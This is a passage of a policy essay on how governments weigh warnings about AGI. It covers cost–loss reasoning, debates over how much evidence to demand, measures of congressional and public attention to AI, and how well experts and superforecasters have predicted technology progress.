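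At a ratio of 0.1, a government that follows the rule will take 380 of its 460 precautions against dangers that were never real. Experiments can test whether voters blame officials for false alarms. If they do, officials will want a higher probability than the rule requires before they act.

The same arithmetic clarifies Goldman's point about agreement. The first warner is four times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it is not, so a warning multiplies the odds of danger by four, from 1:19 to 4:19, or 17 percent. A second warning from someone equally reliable, whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:19, or 46 percent. That is as high as after one warning from the more careful warner, and enough for a government with a ratio of 0.3 to act. But if the second warner repeats whatever the first says, as in Goldman's example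 of a guru with slavish disciples, the probability stays at 17 percent, no matter how many followers join in.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru carefully, because that choice is some evidence that the guru is reliable. But officials who already know the guru's record will learn little from the choice.

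The cost–loss rule relies on several assumptions:

- **The precaution works completely.** If it prevents only half the loss, the required probability doubles. At a ratio of 0.1 it becomes 20 percent, and the first warner's 17 percent is no longer enough.
- **Officials must decide now.** If they could cheaply learn more first, waiting might be better even when p is above C/L. If the precaution will soon become useless, they have less reason to wait.
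- **Costs and losses are in the same units, and only averages matter.** A government that especially fears catastrophe will act at a lower probability. The rule also ignores who pays and who benefits.
- **Officials know the base rate and the warner's error rates.** With a base rate of 1 percent instead of 5, the first warner's warning raises the probability to only about 4 percent, and neither government should act.

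### How much proof to demand

The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction have no basis that a government could defend. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no comparable past events and no established theory, so they have to rely on judgement.

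Forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A precaution that costs 1 percent of the loss it would prevent would be worth taking on the first estimate but not on the second.

Track records cannot show who is better at forecasting rare disasters, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the two answered different sets of questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better squared-error score. If they answered the same questions, differences in difficulty would cancel out and tens of thousands of forecasts would probably be enough, but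 that is still far more than anyone could collect about rare disasters.

They also object on democratic grounds. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, especially if the policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. In their example, a forecaster's unexplained number would not justify limiting the open release of AI models, which would require people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk.

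Officials still have to choose when they lack a reliable probability. A government that declines a precaution is acting as if the probability p were below the cost–loss ratio C/L, an assumption no better supported than its opposite. The rule also does not require an exact probability. At a C/L of 0.001, for example, both of the tournament's median estimates would justify acting. But when the possible loss is human extinction, C/L can become so small that the rule would justify almost any precaution in response to almost any scare.

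Omaar cites the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. She thinks halting the research would have been misguided. Physicists had good reason to be reassured, since cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody has a similar record for AI that exceeds human abilities, so although the example shows that an extreme warning can be wrong, it doesn't establish that warnings about such AI are.

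Casper and colleagues also object to the demand for proof, arguing that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and an unprecedented danger leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers had neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. Officials who wait for evidence will therefore neglect some kinds of risk more than others.

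Casper and colleagues then distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models with a government body, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

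The cost–loss rule supports this distinction because a reporting requirement usually costs less than a ban, and so is worthwhile at a lower probability of loss. A reporting requirement may also improve later warnings. In the worked example, replacing the first warner with the more careful one would save a government with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 about 285 units over the 2,000 cases, or 1.4 percent of one loss per case. It would be worth paying up to that amount for the better information.

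Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" and to suggest that many of their other requirements would be trivial for companies already planning similar steps. An independent risk assessment costs much more than filling in a registration form. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of self-selection suggests that bias in the evidence can also exaggerate risks.

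The two positions overlap on costly restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor object to these most strongly, and Casper and colleagues think ignorance can sometimes justify postponing them. A government could accept both arguments by requiring companies to report what they find while refusing to ban anything on the basis of a survey. This compromise fails if a costly restriction must take effect before good evidence is available, as may happen when a capability grows exponentially. Officials would then have to act on a disputed probability or risk acting too late.

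### Who gains from talk of AGI

Critics of AGI forecasts often point to who makes them. An executive who predicts AGI within a few years makes their company look more valuable, and may draw policymakers' attention away from harm that its products already cause. On this view, governments should not set their priorities by what the industry says about its own future.

Casper and colleagues show that industry can also gain from calls to wait. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and companies used similar arguments against action on acid rain and climate change. A 2024 article called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" AI policy. Five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president and several company founders, had industry positions that the article did not list. A note added later disclosed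 that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were.

Goldman's test of interests works well when only one of two experts has a reason to mislead. When both do, officials have to look at each claim separately. A company benefits from saying that its technology will soon be very powerful, so officials should discount that claim heavily when the company makes it. It has less to gain from saying that it may lose control of the technology and needs strict regulation, although a large firm may welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. An employee who gives up pay or shares to issue a warning has an interest in staying silent, which makes the warning more credible on this test, though the employee can still be mistaken.

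A motive to exaggerate also does not make a claim false. If a company would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was true, the announcement is not evidence either way. In the worked example, the probability would stay at the base rate of 5 percent rather than fall to zero, and officials would still need to ask people who have less to gain.

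## Counting attention: hearings, speeches, bills and polls

Legislatures publish records of who testified, what members said and which bills became law. Researchers use these records to measure how much attention a technology gets from government, and polls to measure how much it gets from the public. If the theories of limited attention are right, the counts from legislative records should stay low for years and then jump, and legislatures should discuss a technology far more often than they pass laws about it.

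### Comparing technologies

Ranking technologies by attention requires counting the same thing in the same way for each. Nobody appears to have published such a count of hearings or bills for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, nanotechnology and cryptocurrency. Comparing separate counts would be misleading because the search terms differ so much in breadth. "Biotechnology" covers a whole industry, from seeds to vaccines, while "quantum computing" refers to one kind of machine.

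The dates of major federal laws allow a rough comparison of technologies. The US Congress passed an act on nanotechnology research in 2003 and one on quantum research in 2018, and an act on AI research took effect at the start of 2021. Congress's first major cryptocurrency law, passed in 2025, set rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The three research acts mainly funded or coordinated work on the technology, which fits the prediction that governments promote a technology before they turn to its dangers. These dates don't show how much attention each technology received, but a yearly series on attention exists for AI.

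### Official records on AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from a Stanford University institute, counts the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI. There were 5 in 2017 and still only 18 in 2022. In 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, there were 131, and in 2025 there were 102. Almost all of the growth therefore came in a single year. The report's other counts have also risen steeply:

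| Count | Early figure | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress | 5 (2017) | 102 |
| US federal regulations on AI | 1 (2016) | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | Fewer than 10 (2020) | 150 |
| AI laws passed by G20 countries | 0 (2016) | 11 |

The 2025 edition also counted mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries. Mentions rose by 21 percent between 2023 and 2024, and ninefold from 2016. The 2026 edition counted laws instead.

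Industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025. Over the same period, academics' share fell from 26 to 15 percent and government witnesses' share from 35 to 10 percent. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although its "other" category, which includes civil society and nonprofit organisations, is slightly larger at 38 percent. The early shares come from so few witnesses that 13 percent may be only three people. Academics probably testify more often than before, since 15 percent of 102 witnesses is about 15 people, but they now appear alongside many more company representatives.

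A count of witnesses also reveals little about what they discussed. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke about general AI governance and 74 about national security and defence. The other categories include finance, health and energy, but there is none for AGI or for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The figures therefore cannot show whether legislators are discussing specialists' most serious forecasts.

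Sorting hearings by title would not solve this. The title of one House hearing, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", suggests a discussion of competition with China, but Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi opened the hearing with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a rogue AI army. Peter Wildeford, whose account appears in thezvi's blog post *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held.

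Hearing counts also leave out private meetings. In 2023 and 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held three briefings on AI for all senators and nine "AI Insight Forums", all closed to the public, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. The same article claims that Congress paid little attention to AI between those briefings and the spring of 2026, even though 102 witnesses testified in 2025. The claim may still be right, because a hearing usually involves one committee and most members can ignore it.

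Counts of laws and regulations add together measures with opposite aims. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or rescind actions taken under his predecessor's AI safety order if they conflicted with his own policy, and Stanford HAI counts this order as an AI regulation. Its count of state laws includes Montana's Right to Compute Act, which limits government restrictions on computing. The state count also covers only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it misses any that regulate "automated decisions" or "deepfakes" without using that phrase.

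International comparisons need even more care. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a regularly updated register, covered 68 countries by May 2026. Its entries range from new criminal laws in Chile to a committee seminar in Algeria. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act reduces the need for national laws, so a low count in an EU country may only mean that the EU has already legislated.

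The register supports the prediction that there would be more discussion than law. Brazil's Congress is discussing more than 40 AI bills, but by Stanford HAI's count it had passed only three AI laws by the end of 2025.

### Which members of Congress discuss AGI

Several people have searched for legislators' own statements to find out what individual members think about AI. For a review published in January 2026, a researcher used Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 members took AGI seriously, and the search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 of the roughly 535 members.

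The researcher checked the review's quotations and some of its scores, but called the scores noisy. "Taking AGI seriously" is also a loose category. Of the 21 members the review named, seven were mainly or only concerned about losing an AI race to China. The review quoted Representative Eric Burlison as saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which many people who doubt that AGI is near would accept.

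The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group in Washington, tracks how many current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control. By mid-2026 there were 40, or about 7 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. By the essay's count, only about three members push for safety even when it does them some harm.

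The essay also reports that the number of members had grown from a handful in early 2023 and was doubling about every 5.5 months. That rate cannot describe the whole period. Over 41 months, it would turn five members into about 875, more than Congress has. Growth from 5 to 40 in that time is three doublings, or one about every 14 months. The faster rate may describe a recent stretch, but it cannot continue for long, because every member would be on the list within two years.

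Such a total also still includes members who mentioned the subject once and then lost interest. The AI Policy Network can also raise the number through its own lobbying. Its president of government affairs, Mark Beall, testified at the House hearing that opened with *The Matrix*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda asking him there whether a country that lost control of its AI could give rise to an independent AGI. The January review listed Tokuda on the basis of very limited public statements and gave this question as the example.

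Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, collected public statements and bills from 256 members and classed each member's attitude to AI in general as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical, while less than 15 percent of each party took the opposite view.

Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category. The first version listed a dozen more Democrats as critical, but their staff objected that the label was too simple. Representative Dave Min, for example, had told a roundtable that he feared a revolution if politicians did not start dealing properly with AI's challenges. After the email he sent a statement that also praised AI's "tremendous innovation", and Mathur moved him to "mixed". Only one Republican office asked for a change, to describe its member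 as very positive. The database therefore partly records how members want to appear, and the gap between the parties would have been wider without these corrections.

The January review found no clear party split over AGI, although most of the members who worried most about a risk to humanity were Democrats. This is compatible with NOTUS's result, because the two projects measured different things. A Democrat who objects to data centres raising electricity bills and one who fears loss of control both count as "critical". A Republican can believe AGI is close and still want light regulation, especially if they also think China will get there first. The review found substantial statements from about 380 members, about 50% more than Mathur did, so the number of members with a recorded view depends heavily on how hard someone searches and what they accept as a view.

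Lists like these go out of date within months. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar is his partner on the bill. Casar was not on the January list, though Sanders was.

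### What organisations told the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which later received 1,534 written submissions. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports an exact-word search of those submissions. "Cyber" appeared in 518, or 34 percent. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", 15 mentioned "artificial general intelligence" and one mentioned "takeover".

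The method exaggerates these differences. A search for "cyber" also finds "cybersecurity" and "cybercrime", while a search for the full phrase "artificial general intelligence" misses submissions that use only the abbreviation or describe the same danger in other words. An update to the essay acknowledges that about 7 percent of the submissions, or roughly 100, raise concerns related to loss of control. Only about ten of these discuss human extinction, permanent loss of power or an uncontrollable superintelligence.

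Even a perfect search would find only what organisations chose to write. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation from about ten groups. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the submission named no specific risk because the groups worried that officials would dismiss the whole letter if it mentioned one they disagreed with. A low count of alarming words can therefore mean that people are not worried, or that they think it unwise to tell officials they are. The submissions also show little about governments' own priorities, since the essay treats them mainly as evidence about civil society.

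### Worry and salience

Most Americans are worried about AI when pollsters ask them directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 30 percent said US companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said companies should slow down. The following week, Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast.

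Salience is how readily people think of an issue when a pollster asks them what matters most and doesn't offer a list. The polling firm Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) shows that from April to October 2026, no more than 1 percent gave an answer in the category "Advancement of computers/technology". In October, 26 percent named the government and 17 percent the cost of living.

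Polls that offer a list of issues also put AI well below the economy. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs came far ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the November elections. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) describes another AP-NORC poll, in which about 8 in 10 registered voters wanted Congress to make the cost of living one of its highest priorities and about 7 in 10 said the same of ending the war with Iran.

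Other pollsters found a similar order. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) presents a Pew survey in which the economy came first. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the leading priorities. Everyday concerns dominate abroad too. Gallup's *The World’s Most Important Problem* (2026), which covers 107 countries, found that the main ones were the economy, work, governance and safety.

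Either kind of poll would mislead a politician who took it as the true measure of public opinion. People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about human survival without giving anything up, and many may not think about AI again until the next survey. Quinnipiac did ask about a trade-off, and 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, but few respondents would expect to notice the slowdown.

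Gallup's open-ended question has the opposite fault. It asks for the most important problem, so an issue that everyone ranks third could score close to zero. It may also record some worries about AI under other headings. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. A worker with this fear who answers "unemployment" probably won't appear in the technology category. Small changes are also hard to detect. In a sample of 1,000, 1 percent is ten people, so a rise to 2 percent between two polls could easily be chance.

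The public's worries about AI also differ from the warnings about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Local effects also produce strong opposition. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), a Gallup report, found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre near them, and 48 percent of all Americans were strongly opposed. A legislator can respond to these voters by blocking a data centre without believing, or even hearing, any forecast about AGI.

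### Whether officials follow the public, the press or specialists

Researchers can look for influence by checking whose attention shifts first. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages about AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020. Schiff used time-series models to test whether changes in public discussion predicted later changes in members' discussion. Public discussion of AI in general did, but when Schiff separated economic, geopolitical and ethical messages, only the public's economic messages had an effect.

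This is the most direct test of public influence on Congress's attention to AI, but it has serious limits. Twitter users are not typical voters. If a news story prompts both the public and members of Congress to post, and the public posts sooner, the public will appear to lead. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, when very few members said much about AI.

Voters' priorities cannot easily explain the recent interest in AGI. The AI Policy Network's list was growing quickly by mid-2026, while the share of Americans who named technology as the country's top problem stayed at or below 1 percent. Members who raised the subject may still have noticed how many people express concern when asked, and expected it to become a higher priority for voters.

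There is less evidence about the influence of the press. The New York University study of state legislators' tweets found no substantial effect from national media. Yearly totals of congressional witnesses can't separate the influence of the press from that of the public, because millions of people tried ChatGPT while journalists were writing about it. Still, the timing suggests that a product people could use did more to bring AI before committees than years of earlier forecasts.

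Specialists get access, but mostly through companies. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory showing that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, including 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. These categories are based on employers, so a safety researcher at an AI company and its chief lobbyist both count as industry. The rise in industry witnesses in Congress could likewise mean that members now hear more from either the people who know the technology best or those who sell it.

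Some members may also be better able to follow what specialists tell them. The January review noted that three of the members most concerned about AI safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. But three people are too few to establish a pattern, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already interested in AI.

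Members of Congress also influence one another's views of technology. Representative Seth Magaziner told NOTUS that he first realised how important AI was in 2023, when Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker, called it the most important issue Congress would face. He didn't say who had convinced her. Specialists' forecasts may reach most members this way, through a senior politician they trust, in which case a search of public statements would miss the specialists' role.

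Politicians also cite specialists in support of things they already want. Sanders and Casar both cited AI researchers' warnings when they promoted their ban on superintelligence, as Common Dreams reports, but Sanders had taken AGI seriously long before. To tell whether specialists persuaded a member or were only cited, researchers would have to date the member's first statement about AGI and identify what preceded it, such as a briefing, a news story or a letter from a constituent. The record rarely shows this, but Tokuda began her question by referring to testimony that Beall had just given.

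## Forecasting records: how well specialists have predicted technology

Politicians who cite specialists' warnings rarely mention how often those specialists have been right. Measuring specialists' accuracy requires dated predictions, known outcomes and other people's predictions for comparison. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides all three for a few technologies.

### The 2022 tournament

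The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores participants' answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had closed by mid-2025. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them domain experts and the rest superforecasters.

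Three of the AI questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. Another question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

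| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer. The difference was large enough to change a decision. In 2022, an official with a cost–loss ratio of 0.2 would have prepared for this much progress if they relied on the experts' average forecast, but would have waited if they relied on the superforecasters'.

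The Brier score is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, treated as a yes-or-no question about 2025, the experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of gold and score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. The superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent and score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. If AI had not won gold, both would have scored below 0.01. Two low probabilities therefore get similar Brier scores, even though the experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did.

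The difference is clearer when the experts' probability is divided by the other group's. On the olympiad question the ratio is 8.6/2.3, or 3.7, and multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65. An observer who had trusted the two groups equally would then have odds of 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But this multiplication assumes that the four results were independent. All of them depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

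Averages can also mislead. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.0225 for professional forecasters, far better than the 0.1352 for OpenAI's model o3 (lower is better). The professionals' score is a median, equivalent to giving an 85 percent probability to something that then happened. Their mean was 0.1573, because they were confidently wrong on some questions. If o3's score is also a mean, the professionals did slightly worse than the model on that measure.

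The tournament's experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better record on AI may therefore come as much from specialists' usual optimism about their field as from knowledge.

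Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suits both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

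Accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with participants' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so an official cannot use the record to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they don't expect an embarrassing correction. More questions close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent.

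### Trend rules and solar power

Other reviews of old technology forecasts also support forecasting from simple trends. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had said in 1967 were very likely in the last third of the century. Fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronic components. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013) that quantitative methods gave more accurate dates than expert opinion, but experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all.

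The best-known cost rule is Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936. Under this rule, the cost per unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. For solar panels, the cost has fallen by about 20 percent per doubling. If total production doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, and the cost falls to 0.8⁵, or about a third, of its starting level.

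Official projections of solar power were too low for years. Through much of the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly solar installations levelling off. Installations kept growing, so each new edition started from a higher level than earlier editions had projected. The agency, which advises governments on energy, says these scenarios work out the consequences of existing or announced policies and are not forecasts. This is a fair point about the method, but governments that planned around the scenarios still used figures that were too low.

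Academic models also underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 model projections of the yearly fall in cost between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent and none was above 6 percent, but the cost actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Something that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 on the average projection and $54 on the most optimistic, compared with about $20 at the actual rate.

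In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared cost forecasts from expert surveys with those from simple trend rules for six energy technologies. The trend rules came closer to the costs observed in 2019, but nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

Despite these successes, not every new technology will get cheap quickly. Wright's law predicts a fall in cost only if production continues, and the tournament's hydrogen and carbon-capture forecasts were far too hopeful, as were many companies' dates for driverless cars. Solar panels had decades of cost data and growing production, partly because governments such as Germany's paid for early installations. Forecasts for subsidised technologies therefore depend partly on predicting what governments will do.

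### AI since 2022

Forecasters who followed AI closely made much better predictions for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 people who answered an online survey around the start of that year. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best AI score was 40.7 percent. On a test of machine-learning research, they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. Their forecasts were seven points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

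The same people were less accurate about AI's effects outside these tests. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that it would raise this rating from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI points out that they had less data to extrapolate from for questions like these than for test scores.

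In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but the AI model o3 matched the best team when researchers tested it in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

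The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists on this test. By the experts' own figures, the danger they had expected in the 2030s had already arrived, and an official who had read only their dates would have waited to act. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the experts estimated that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would cut the yearly risk from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent.

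A later experiment gave reason to doubt how well such test scores indicate danger. The nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could be due to chance.

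Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict these results. For the group with AI, the median superforecaster predicted 16 percent success and the median virologist 40 percent. Virologists predicted 30 percent for the group without AI, perhaps because people who do such work every day forget how hard it was to learn. The forecasts show that people who underestimate what AI can do in a test can overestimate how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory. They don't prove that generalists are better at such questions, because the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

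Many forecasts of AI capabilities have become outdated within months. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, company staff and superforecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave of the survey, in which the median expert predicted that AI would score 33 percent on a coding test by the end of 2030. AI reached that score soon after the survey closed.

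Something similar happened in the eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

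Superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors. In 2022 they predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI result in the table above, but they later expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Between the first and eighth waves, they also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

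Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. Their financial interest is still a good reason to check their claims, but a policymaker who ignored them for that reason would have been further from the truth than one who believed them and allowed for a delay.

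### When AGI will arrive

Most forecasts that policymakers hear about AGI are dates, and these have changed a great deal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Similar surveys in 2016 and 2022 had given 2061 and 2060. The date moved one year earlier in the six years to 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

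The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as a year of news does. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which a development would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put the 50 percent point 34 years away. The forecast date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for automating all occupations, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Governments therefore can't rely on these surveys for a date to plan around, but they can use them to see whether researchers have changed their minds, provided each survey uses the same wording.

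The LEAP panel defines AGI more narrowly, as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The 2050 date therefore depends on AGI arriving at all, a condition that news reports could easily omit by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 percent chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

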